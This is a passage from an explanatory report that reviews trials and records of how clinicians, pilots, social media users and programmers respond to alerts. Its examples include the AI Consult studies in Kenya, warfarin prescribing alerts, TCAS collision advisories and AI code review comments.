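Active deployment also brought red alerts closer to commands. They were still worded as recommendations, but managers now counted how many each clinician left unresolved. A clinician might also clear a red alert by rewording the notes without changing the care. The physicians' grades offer some protection against this, though they were also based on the notes.

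Clinicians may also have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first alert on any part was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. The clinicians apparently avoided some mistakes before the software could flag them, which suggests that telling people what to do doesn't necessarily stop them from learning.

The colours matched the physicians' judgement fairly well for treatment. Physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the last treatment alert was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. These figures are limited evidence of the alerts' precision, because errors were so common that an alert placed at random would have coincided with one about half the time, and the error the physicians found may not have been the one the software flagged. For tests, the colours did not track errors,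 which occurred in about 30% of visits whatever the colour.

Checking the alerts made visits longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it. If the average difference was similar, clinicians spent roughly an extra hour for each diagnostic error they avoided, although they also avoided some treatment errors in that time.

Among the cases Penda reviewed, two patients died, one in each group. The first was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician did not have AI Consult. The software, running silently, had produced several red alerts calling for closer examination of the heart and lungs. The second was an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen. The clinician had AI Consult, which produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. This happened early in the first month, when red alerts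 did not appear reliably and Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged them, so nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

Korom and colleagues judged both deaths potentially preventable if the clinicians had seen and followed the alerts. The infant's death is weak evidence about the wording of alerts, because the problem may have been how the alert was displayed. Penda found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm, but in three cases the tool failed to suggest a safer course. In one of these, a woman in early pregnancy received a drug she should not have had.

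Patients reported similar results in both groups. Among those who answered the phone about a week after the visit, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain. Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of care. Those given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those given only appropriate ones, perhaps because they had wanted the medicines.

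### The 2026 trial and its contradictory figures

In a second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and followed them more closely than the first study did, telephoning them 3 and 14 days after the visit.

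The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Family physicians decided which cases counted without knowing which group each patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. From these counts alone, the odds of failure were about 8% higher with AI. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinical officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

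The most likely reason for the reversal is that the two groups of patients attended different clinics. The trial randomised clinicians instead of patients, and the clinicians with AI were not distributed across the network in the same way as those without it. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at clinics like Zimmerman were more likely to have a treatment failure for reasons unrelated to the AI, the raw figures would make the AI look worse than it was.

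An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, with sicker patients | 24 of 800 (3%) | 8 of 200 (4%) |
| Clinic B, with healthier patients | 3 of 200 (1.5%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| Both clinics | 27 of 1,000 (2.7%) | 24 of 1,000 (2.4%) |

The AI lowers the failure rate by a quarter in each clinic, but its overall rate is higher because most of its patients attend the clinic where people are sicker. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The adjusted figure from Kenya mostly avoids the problem by comparing patients within the same clinic. Differences between clinicians may also have contributed, since a few who saw many difficult cases could shift totals as small as 102 and 94.

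The adjusted estimate is the better guide, but it does not establish a benefit, because its confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of treatment failure to an 8% increase. Michigan Public reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant, and a listener could easily take this to mean that fewer patients in the AI group had failures. Agweyu and colleagues estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

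The trial was too small to settle the matter. Agweyu and colleagues had planned it to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which would be an unusually large effect for a pop-up. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients. Another, Alastair Denniston, pointed out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, so better reasoning may hardly change their outcomes.

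The comparison may also have understated the tool's effect. The trial began in the same network four days after the 2025 study ended, so some clinicians in the group without AI had probably used the tool before. If they kept habits they learned from it, the two groups would have differed less.

Agweyu and colleagues found clearer differences in the records. Physicians graded 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with AI. But the software let clinicians copy its suggestions into the record, so the physicians may sometimes have been grading the AI's writing. The groups did not differ significantly on more specific measures, such as whether feverish patients received antibiotics correctly, though these comparisons involved far fewer patients.

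### Safe advice that clinicians only partly followed

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated the advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in 424, about 92% in total. It rated 42 alerts as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree and 40 as neutral. Yet clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases (19.5%), partly in 573 and not at all in 232 (23.2%).

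The 92% counts advice that was safe and appropriate, which can include advice given when the clinician had made no error, such as recommending a sensible extra test. It therefore doesn't measure the alerts' precision. Njeri told Michigan Public that she found the recommendations helpful about half the time and that the others were rarely wrong. An alert that is unhelpful but not wrong takes time but does little damage if the clinician follows it, unlike a false penicillin alert that leads a doctor to choose a worse drug.

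The panel thought clinicians had good reason for their response in only 284 of the 1,000 cases. Clinicians ignored the alert in at most 232 of the other 716, so in at least 484 cases the panel disapproved of the response even though the clinician had followed some or all of the advice. A typical red alert recommends several things, such as stopping a drug, starting another and teaching the parent which symptoms to watch for, so clinicians can easily do one and skip the rest. Clinicians might comply more fully with an alert that recommends a single action, but neither study tested this.

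During this trial, Penda added no incentives to use the tool, whereas in 2025 it had coached and ranked clinicians. The lack of incentives may help explain the partial compliance, but the two studies measured compliance differently, so comparing their figures cannot establish how much the coaching mattered.

Both studies compared sending no message with sending one that combined informing and telling. They therefore show what happens when clinicians get a second opinion, but not whether a question would have worked better. Penda could test this fairly easily. The model already returns its reason and recommended action separately, so the software could show some clinicians only the reason, others both, and a third group a question about the same problem.

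### A hard stop that delayed treatment

Two trials at the University of Pennsylvania came closer to isolating the effect of an alert's form. Both involved warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots and makes bleeding more likely. In the first, Brian Strom and colleagues tried to stop doctors from ordering it with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that further increases the risk of bleeding. Strom called this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system.

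Strom and colleagues randomised 1,981 doctors and nurse practitioners at two hospitals in August 2006. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the alert was a pop-up stating that the system could not process the order because of a significant interaction. Prescribers could get round it by entering one particular reason, the prevention of a type of pneumonia, or by telephoning the pharmacist. Strom and colleagues called this a "nearly hard stop" because prescribers could release the order themselves by entering that reason. In the comparison group, a pharmacist telephoned the prescriber about the drug combination, as was already the hospital's practice.

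Prescribers whose orders were blocked did not order the drug for at least ten minutes after 111 of 194 alerts (57%). The comparison group did the same in 20 of 148 cases (14%). But four patients in the first group had to wait for a drug they needed, for up to three days according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. None of them came to harm, according to Penn Medicine. The researchers ended the trial early, in February 2007.

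The university's ethics board had at first rejected the trial. It was so sure the block would help that it considered it unethical to leave half the prescribers with the pharmacist's call instead.

Strom thought the delays probably happened because prescribers were distracted partway through and never phoned the pharmacist. The Saudi hospitals' hard stop for allergies avoids part of this problem by letting the prescriber send the order to a colleague within the software, though the colleague still has to answer. In an editorial quoted by International Business Times, the physician David Bates argued that going without the antibiotic was more dangerous for these patients than taking the two drugs together, because the antibiotic is the best treatment for some serious infections.

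The trial's measure of success also concealed the harm, because Strom and colleagues counted a response as desirable if the prescriber did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. A doctor who rightly wanted the drug but forgot to telephone after being blocked would count as a success. At the comparison group's rate, prescribers would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders anyway, so the block stopped roughly 85 more. There was one serious delay for about every 21 of these extra stopped orders, and most of those 21 patients would probably not have bled even on both drugs.

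The pop-up told the prescriber about a problem and removed control over the order. Prescribers in the comparison group got a telephone call from a person instead, so the result cannot separate the effects of the block, the wording and the use of a pop-up rather than a call. The trial also shows that a style can achieve excellent compliance while harming patients who are exceptions to the rule.

Other alerts have had similar side effects. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. But in one study, infections after heart surgery rose when a hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten preventive courses of antibiotics.

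### An alert that demanded a reason

The second trial tested a gentler way to make prescribers pay attention. In *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) studied orders that combined warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, another combination that can cause bleeding. They randomised 1,963 clinicians to an ordinary commercial alert that needed no response or a new one that did. According to a registry entry for the trial, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*, the new alert made prescribers pause and enter a specific reason for overriding it.

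This trial is one of the few in a working hospital to compare something like asking with informing. The new alert did no better. Prescribers dropped the order after 114 of the 464 new alerts (25%) and 154 of the 560 ordinary ones (28%). After adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high with the new alert, but the confidence interval (0.69 to 2.16) is consistent with either a useful reduction or a large increase.

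Prescribers may have treated the request for a reason as a formality, as the Birmingham doctors did. Or they may have had good reasons to keep their orders despite the alert, since some patients on warfarin do need a painkiller. Both explanations seem plausible, and the share of dropped orders is consistent with either.

The two trials ran at the same university in overlapping periods, but they involved different drugs and comparison groups, so comparing them does not establish that blocking works and asking does not. Prescribers may have found the painkiller warning less convincing. A fairer test would use the same pair of drugs and randomise prescribers to a statement, a request for a reason or a block.

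### Written reasons for antibiotics

A request for a reason did change prescribing in a later trial. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) tested three ways to reduce antibiotic prescriptions for colds and other respiratory infections that antibiotics do not help. The trial included 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. Each practice received none, one, two or all three of the following interventions for 18 months.

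Under accountable justification, clinicians who ordered an antibiotic were asked for a written reason, which was visible in the patient's record. If they left it blank, the record showed that they had given no justification. If they cancelled the antibiotic, they didn't need to give a reason. Suggested alternatives used a pop-up that told clinicians about other treatments and gave them a quick way to order them. The third intervention was an email comparing each clinician's prescribing with that of the practices' best performers, which is closer to informing and arrived well away from the decision.

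| Intervention | Inappropriate prescribing at the start | After 18 months | Fall beyond the control group's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |

Antibiotic prescribing fell by 11 percentage points even in practices with no intervention, perhaps because clinicians knew that researchers were watching and had received education about antibiotics. Meeker and colleagues found that accountable justification and peer comparison each produced a significant further reduction, but suggested alternatives did not.

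This does not prove that asking beat telling, because the estimates for the two differ by only two points and their confidence intervals overlap widely. A significant result for one and a non-significant result for the other is much weaker evidence than a direct comparison showing a difference. The suggestions appeared as options that clinicians could ignore, so the trial did not test a firm instruction such as "Do not prescribe an antibiotic".

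The effect of accountable justification also had causes other than the question itself. Clinicians had to type an answer, they knew that others might read it, and leaving the box empty produced an embarrassing note. Any of these could discourage a prescription even if the clinician never reconsidered the medical reasons for it. To isolate the effect of the question, researchers would have to ask some clinicians for a reason after telling them that the answer would be discarded.

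Strom's alert also prompted clinicians for a reason. The results may differ because of who would read the reason, but they may also differ because of the decision itself. An antibiotic for a cold is almost never right, so few clinicians could write a convincing justification, whereas a painkiller for someone on warfarin is sometimes defensible. Requiring a reason should work best where good reasons are rare, and a designer could check how rare they are before launch by asking experts to review a sample of the orders that would trigger the alert.

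The effect faded after the question was removed. Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017) followed the practices for 12 months after ending all the interventions. Inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in practices that had used accountable justification and fell from 14.2% to 11.8% in the control group, so the gap shrank from about eight percentage points to less than two. Prescribing rose less after peer comparison, from 4.8% to 6.3%, and after suggested alternatives, from 7.4% to 8.8%, although the last estimate was very uncertain.

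So having to write down their reasons for a year and a half did not give most clinicians a lasting habit of thinking them through. This counts against the hope, raised by research on programming students, that questions help later even when they make little difference at first. But the clinicians already knew that antibiotics do not cure colds, so they had less to learn than the students. They also still faced pressure from patients and a lack of time after the prompt was removed.

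### A second look before posting

Social media companies can run such trials on a much larger scale. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2022), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, tested a prompt on Twitter (now X). When software flagged a tweet as offensive before it was posted, the user saw the question "Want to review this before Tweeting?" and could post the tweet anyway, edit it or delete it. Users in the control group saw no prompt.

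The prompt is a question combined with a soft stop. Users posted 69% of the flagged messages unchanged, revised 22% and deleted 9%. The prompted group posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than the control group, and part of that reduction came from messages they wrote later rather than the flagged ones. Replies to the prompted tweets were also less likely to be offensive.

The 6% reduction in offensive tweets is small compared with the 31% of flagged messages that people revised or deleted. Many of the revised messages were probably still offensive, and the software did not prompt users about every offensive message. Counting offensive tweets on this scale also requires software, so users who learned to phrase insults in ways it missed would be counted as having improved.

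The trial cannot show that the question itself mattered, because the prompt also interrupted the user, implied that the message was offensive and revealed that a machine was checking it. A statement that the message might offend, or a five-second delay with no words, might have worked as well. Testing this would have required more groups, and Twitter had enough users to add them.

Social media users and clinicians also need different things from an alert. Someone about to post an insult generally knows what it means, so a pause may be enough to make them reconsider. But a pause alone would have given Njeri no reason to listen to the boy's heart.

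## Override rates and compliance in hospitals, aircraft and code review

Hospitals, air traffic agencies and software projects keep records of how people respond to alerts in everyday work. Nobody randomly assigned these people to different alert styles. Most of the alerts state a problem or name an action, and very few ask a question, so the records are better evidence about informing and telling than about asking.

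Many studies of hospital records report an override rate, which mixes right overrides with wrong ones. In the terms of the earlier model, where p is precision, f is the share of real errors corrected and g is the share of correct actions wrongly changed,

override rate = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − g)

The term p(1 − f) represents the real errors that people left in place, and (1 − p)(1 − g) represents the correct actions they kept. Suppose two doctors each get 100 alerts, 10 of which point to real errors.

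| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors corrected | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Correct orders kept | 90 of 90 | 80 of 90 |
| Override rate | 90% | 90% |

Doctor A and Doctor B have the same override rate, even though Doctor A was right every time and Doctor B missed every real error. Compliance rates don't distinguish them either, since both doctors complied with 10 alerts. To tell them apart, someone has to review their orders.

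### Right and wrong overrides in hospitals

Doctors override between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, according to an older review that Ancker and colleagues cite. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) found nearly the same range, 46% to 96%, across 23 studies and collected reviewers' judgements of whether the overrides were appropriate. The table shows the lowest and highest figures from the individual studies, which differ slightly from the ranges in the 2020 review's abstract.

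| Subject of the alert | Alerts that doctors overrode | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Duplicate drug | 29–96% | 82–98% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |

One of these studies, by Nanji and colleagues, shows that an override rate doesn't indicate whether the overrides were appropriate. Doctors treating outpatients overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate but only 12% of the kidney overrides. So for every 100 alerts of each type, doctors wrongly overrode about 6 allergy alerts and 69 kidney alerts. A hospital that looked only at override rates would treat the two alerts as equally troublesome, although it should probably cut back the allergy alert and find out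 why doctors ignore the kidney one.

The reviewers' judgements are less reliable than they appear. Two of the studies covered intensive care units in 2016, and reviewers judged 82% of the overrides of drug interaction alerts appropriate in one and none in the other. The units may have used different alerts, but the studies also used their own criteria for appropriateness. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely with each other, which shows that they applied the same criteria but doesn't establish that the criteria were right.

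Many judgements also depended on what the doctor promised to do. "Will monitor" was one of the most common reasons doctors gave for an override, and reviewers could accept it if monitoring was a sensible response to the risk. The safety of the override then depended on whether anyone did the monitoring. Only five of the 23 studies examined harm to patients, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more harm from drugs.

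Reviewing overrides also misses cases where clinicians wrongly accept an alert, so it provides no evidence about overreliance. The doctors studied by Nanji and colleagues accepted 23% of the allergy alerts, which probably denied some patients a drug they could have tolerated. The panel that judged 1,000 of AI Consult's red alerts in Kenya came closer to measuring overreliance, because it rated both the advice and the clinician's response, including cases where the clinician complied.

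### Newer figures and what counts as an override

Recent override rates vary as widely as the old ones. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu, 2026) cites earlier work that puts the rate for drug interaction alerts consistently above 90%. But in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025), clinicians overrode only 37% of the 2,361 alerts that appeared when someone prescribed a painkiller such as ibuprofen to a patient whose genes slow the breakdown of such drugs.

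Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had a record of taking such painkillers before, but 37 of 949, or about 4%, when there was no such record. They seem to have treated earlier use as evidence that the drug was safe, much as Masud and colleagues did for drug allergies. That inference is weaker here, because a patient can take a painkiller for months before it causes bleeding or kidney damage.

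The rate also varied by specialty, from 4% in emergency departments to 57% in rheumatology. Rheumatologists treat many patients who have taken these drugs for years, so they may have had good reasons to continue. They may instead have been more confident than the evidence justified, and the records don't show which explanation is right.

Some overrides only postpone a decision. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025), an alert recommended treatment for high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, and users overrode it in 742 of 1,243 cases (60%). In 650 of those cases, they selected the reason that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These are reasonable steps before changing a prescription, but they may also be convenient reasons to select when dismissing an alert, and the override rate does not distinguish between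 the two. Some doctors wrote in comments that they were leaving the decision to another physician, so an alert can reach someone who does not consider the decision theirs.

Other overrides are right because the alert is broken. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes two examples. One alert told doctors to verify a new patient's home medicines, but it appeared if they opened the task before the pharmacist had finished their part. The other asked nurses to arrange a suicide assessment because of an old diagnosis such as depression, even if the patient had come in for something else. It also had no button for arranging the assessment. Rewording would not have made either alert useful.

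How hard an alert is to ignore strongly affects compliance. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a specialist hospital where pharmacists set each alert to one of three levels. Mandatory alerts intercepted 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings intercepted 54.2%, and reminders intercepted 1.0% (517 of 52,146). The levels also differed in the seriousness of the problem, so the gap is not purely an effect of how hard the alerts were to ignore. The reminders may still have informed some doctors who then kept their prescription for a good reason.

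### Overload and desensitisation

The two explanations of alert fatigue predict different patterns. If clinicians are overloaded, those who receive more alerts, or more useless ones, should accept a smaller share of them. If clinicians become desensitised, they should respond to a new alert often at first and less often over time. Ancker and colleagues looked for both patterns in records from January 2010 to June 2013 at a network of health centres in and around New York.

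The median clinician received more than 4,000 reminders and nearly 1,000 drug alerts a year. The reminders recommended an action, such as a vaccine or a blood test, usually when the clinician opened the patient's record. The drug alerts warned of an allergy or an interaction after the clinician chose a drug. Clinicians accepted about a fifth of the reminders and fewer than 1% of the drug alerts. The two kinds of alert differed in timing, subject and the work they interrupted, so the gap is not evidence that telling clinicians what to do works better than informing them of a risk.

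The results for reminders partly supported the overload explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each extra reminder they received per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. But clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits were no less likely to accept reminders. The number of reminders and their lack of new information seemed to matter more than how busy the clinician was.

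If the 30% drop is a causal effect, adding even a useful reminder can reduce the total number that clinicians act on. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit, close to the median of 3.2, and accepts 20% of them, or 0.60 per visit. With a fourth reminder, acceptance falls to 14%, and the total falls to 0.56 per visit.

Fatigue may not fully explain the link between repeated reminders and low acceptance, however. A clinician who orders a flu vaccine will probably not see the same reminder again until the next year, but one who ignores it may see it at every visit. Ignoring reminders would therefore cause repeats as well as result from them. Clinicians whose patients often refuse vaccines would also have low acceptance and many repeats, even without fatigue.

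Clinicians responded fairly consistently to repeated alerts. When they had overridden the first reminder for a patient, they overrode 88% of the later ones, compared with 52% when they had accepted the first. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58%. This could be habit, which Masud and colleagues warn can lead clinicians to miss the alerts that matter. It could also be good sense, because a patient who tolerated a drug in March will probably tolerate it in June. Either way, repeating an alert rarely changed the decision, so removing repeats would save time with little downside.

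Ancker and colleagues found no clear sign of desensitisation. They followed six new reminders for at least six months each. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late winter. Acceptance of two others rose slowly and then declined, and the remaining three had no clear pattern.

Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation, and a study cited by Ancker and colleagues suggests it can happen. When alerts invited doctors to refer patients to a clinical trial, the doctors' response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. But the override rate for the gene-based painkiller alerts showed no significant trend over five years. Desensitisation may depend on whether an alert stays useful to the person who sees it. Doctors gain little from referring patients to someone else's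 trial, and they may run out of suitable patients.

The evidence for overload is also mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. They also cite a randomised trial of public health messages in which each extra message per week reduced the odds of remembering the content by 41%. But an older review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that doctors overrode. Hospitals differ in so many ways that such a comparison could easily miss an effect within each hospital.

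The pharmacists' result also has a simpler explanation. If a hospital removes alerts that everyone rightly overrides, the override rate falls even if nobody responds differently to the alerts that remain. Suppose pharmacists override 93 of 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 of those 93. They would still override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%. To show that fatigue had eased, the hospital would need to compare responses to the same important alerts before and after the change.

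Ancker and colleagues suggest that clinicians may match their responses to how often alerts are useful, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. Someone who finds one alert in ten useful would then act on about one in ten. If they chose that one at random, they would usually act on a false alert and miss the real one. An alert that helps people tell real cases from false ones, for example by showing where its information came from, could improve their choices without changing the override rate.

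In the same records, nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts, though they still accepted fewer than 1%. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners follow guidelines more closely or have less training in pharmacology. Nobody reviewed the orders, so it is unclear whether nurse practitioners were being more careful by accepting correct alerts or more deferential by accepting wrong ones.

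### An AI tool that doctors opened less over time

People may stop using a tool even when its advice is good. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week *Nature Medicine* study of 1,138 patients in a busy emergency department. Doctors in one of two parallel units could consult SHAKED, a decision aid built on several language models. Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate. Yet doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% of opportunities over the study. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

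Use also fell within shifts. Each additional hour on duty reduced the odds that a doctor would open the tool by 28%. At that rate, a doctor with a 68% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 13% chance eight hours later. Yesil attributes the loss of interest to fatigue, but fatigue within a shift cannot by itself explain a decline over four weeks. The novelty may have worn off, or the doctors may have learned which cases the tool helped with. The odds that they would use it were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

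Doctors had to open SHAKED themselves, so they were not dismissing alerts. It resembles the first version of AI Consult, which waited for clinicians to press a button. Having SHAKED open automatically would solve the problem of tired doctors not opening it, but it would also interrupt them at the point in the shift when they seem least willing to read advice. The shift result doesn't contradict Ancker and colleagues' finding on workload, because they measured how many patients a clinician saw in a year, not how long the clinician had been working that day.

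### Pilots and collision warnings

One cockpit alert avoids most of the problems of hospital alerts. Large aircraft carry a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft. When it calculates a risk of collision, it issues a resolution advisory, which instructs the pilots to climb, descend or level off. These instructions are short and rare, and pilots must follow them.

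Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's Going On Up There?*, report a study by Eurocontrol, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic management. The study used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. Aircraft received 1,373 resolution advisories, or one every 6,567 flight hours. A pilot who flies 700 hours a year would get one about every nine years, whereas the clinicians in New York got thousands of alerts a year.

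The study looked at advisories that lasted longer than eight seconds, since international standards give pilots five seconds to begin responding. It compared the aircraft's vertical speed with the speed the advisory required.

| Response to the first advisory | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Not followed, or too weak | 24% | 16% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 18% |
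| Excessive | 4% | 11% |

The 12-second figures leave out advisories that ended sooner, so part of the improvement could come from dropping those cases. Most advisories were in both groups, though, since FlightGlobal reports that 1,184 lasted at least eight seconds and just over 1,000 of these lasted at least twelve. Pilots did worst with instructions to climb or descend, which they followed correctly less than 30% of the time, however long the advisory lasted.

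A pilot sees one or two of these advisories in a decade, so too many alerts cannot explain these results, but low precision might explain some of them. About two thirds of the advisories were instructions to level off, and many of these appear when nothing has gone wrong. An aircraft may be climbing quickly towards its assigned altitude while another flies safely 1,000 feet above that altitude. TCAS calculates the risk from how fast the aircraft are closing and does not account for the pilot's plan to level off. A pilot who is already about to level off may see no need to hurry.

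That would not justify ignoring the instruction, because the pilot may be mistaken about where the other aircraft is or what it will do. The international pilots' association has warned, FlightGlobal reports, that the aircraft a crew can see may not be the one on their display. To reduce the needless advisories, the air traffic controllers' association suggested that controllers avoid telling pilots to keep up a fast climb or descent all the way to their assigned altitude, since this leaves the pilots less freedom to slow down.

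The rarity of these instructions may be part of the problem. A pilot who gets one once in nine years has little practice outside the simulator, and may take several seconds to recognise it and react. Eurocontrol did not study why compliance was poor, so this is only a plausible explanation. But it suggests that cutting the number of alerts, the usual remedy in hospitals, is not enough when people have to act within seconds.

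### Two scores for the same flights

The most alarming result, that a third of pilots went the wrong way, depends heavily on how Eurocontrol scored the radar data. Eurocontrol added a second scoring method in a 2021 update after comments on the study. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* gives the results of both methods for 1,176 advisories.

| | Original method | Added method |
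|---|---|---|
| Followed after 8 seconds | 38% | 55% |
| Followed after 12 seconds | 55% | 54% |
| Opposite direction after 8 seconds | 34% | 1% |
| Opposite direction after 12 seconds | 17% | 1% |

The added method is more lenient when the pilot has to make a large change, and it has a separate category for responses that go in the right direction but not far enough. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,000 feet a minute when TCAS tells the pilot to descend. Eight seconds later, the pilot has slowed the climb to 300 feet a minute. The original method would count this as an opposite response because the aircraft is still climbing, while the added method could count it as a weak response.

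This example does not cover instructions to level off, where "opposite" meant that the vertical speed had increased. Limits of the radar data may have contributed to those cases. The radar could register an event up to three seconds late, and the tracking software estimates an aircraft's vertical speed using assumptions that smooth out its movements. A pilot who reacted on time could therefore appear to react late, or for a moment not at all. Recordings from the aircraft would be more accurate, but airlines rarely share them.

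Compliance was poor under both scoring methods, with pilots not flying about 45% of the advisories as required after 12 seconds. The claim that many pilots do the reverse of what they are told depends on which method is used, and Eurocontrol has not established which is better. The study found no significant difference in compliance between altitudes or between aircraft registered inside and outside the European system, and little difference between types of aircraft. An online summary of the study, last modified in March 2025, gives no compliance figures from later years.

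TCAS changed or replaced its first advisory 171 times, and more than 80% of these changes relaxed the instruction because the danger was passing. In the remaining 30 or so, it told the pilots to climb or descend faster or to reverse direction. Pilots responded wrongly to about half of those, according to Drozdowski and Michalski. The number is small, but a wrong response is most dangerous in these encounters.

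Even for TCAS, compliance does not directly measure safety. Eurocontrol found cases in which a poor response left the aircraft much closer together vertically, but too few to estimate the added risk. The other aircraft's movements and later advisories also affected the outcome. A pilot who ignores a needless instruction to level off sees no consequence and may conclude that ignoring such instructions is safe.

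The study did not compare styles of alert either. It shows that people often fail to promptly follow clear, mandatory instructions that they rarely receive. It cannot show whether the pilots would have done better with a traffic display alone. Asking them a question would take time they do not have.

### AI comments on program code

Code review is a slower setting, where people can dispute the AI's comments. A programmer submits a change to a shared project as a pull request, and colleagues comment on it before anyone adds it. Many projects on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, now use AI tools that also comment. The programmer can usually ignore an AI comment without giving a reason.

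In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) compared 4,486 code review comments from four AI tools with 1,166 comments by people on the same projects. Programmers made the suggested change in response to about 60% of the human comments and between 0.9% and 19.2% of the AI comments, depending on the tool.

The results table in Sun and colleagues' paper shows that these are shares of all comments, although the text describes them as shares of valid comments, meaning those with a specific suggestion. Among valid comments with a clear outcome, the figures were about 79% for people and 1% to 26% for the tools. Vague AI comments therefore explain only a small part of the gap. One tool's comments were often statements that it could not suggest more without further context, which no programmer could act on.

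Two studies from July 2026 used different measures and found much higher figures for newer tools. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) found that someone marked the discussion of an AI comment as resolved 72.9% of the time for Copilot, 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for Codex. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied replies to CodeRabbit, a tool that examines the rest of the project as well as the changed lines. Developers accepted 36.4% of its comments, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%.

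| Study | Which AI comments it counted | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Opening comments in English on changes that projects adopted | The programmer changed the code as suggested | 0.9–19.2% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | All comments found from three tools | Someone marked the discussion as resolved | 54.8–72.9% |
| Lin and colleagues | Only comments that got a reply | The developer agreed to act | 36.4% |

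These rates measure different things, so they can't show how much the tools have improved. If a developer decides to do nothing about a comment and marks the discussion as resolved, Cynthia and colleagues would count that as a success and Sun and colleagues would count it as a failure. Developers also sometimes accept a comment but leave the discussion unresolved. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved discussions in which a developer had replied, and found that the developer had accepted the comment in 114 of them.

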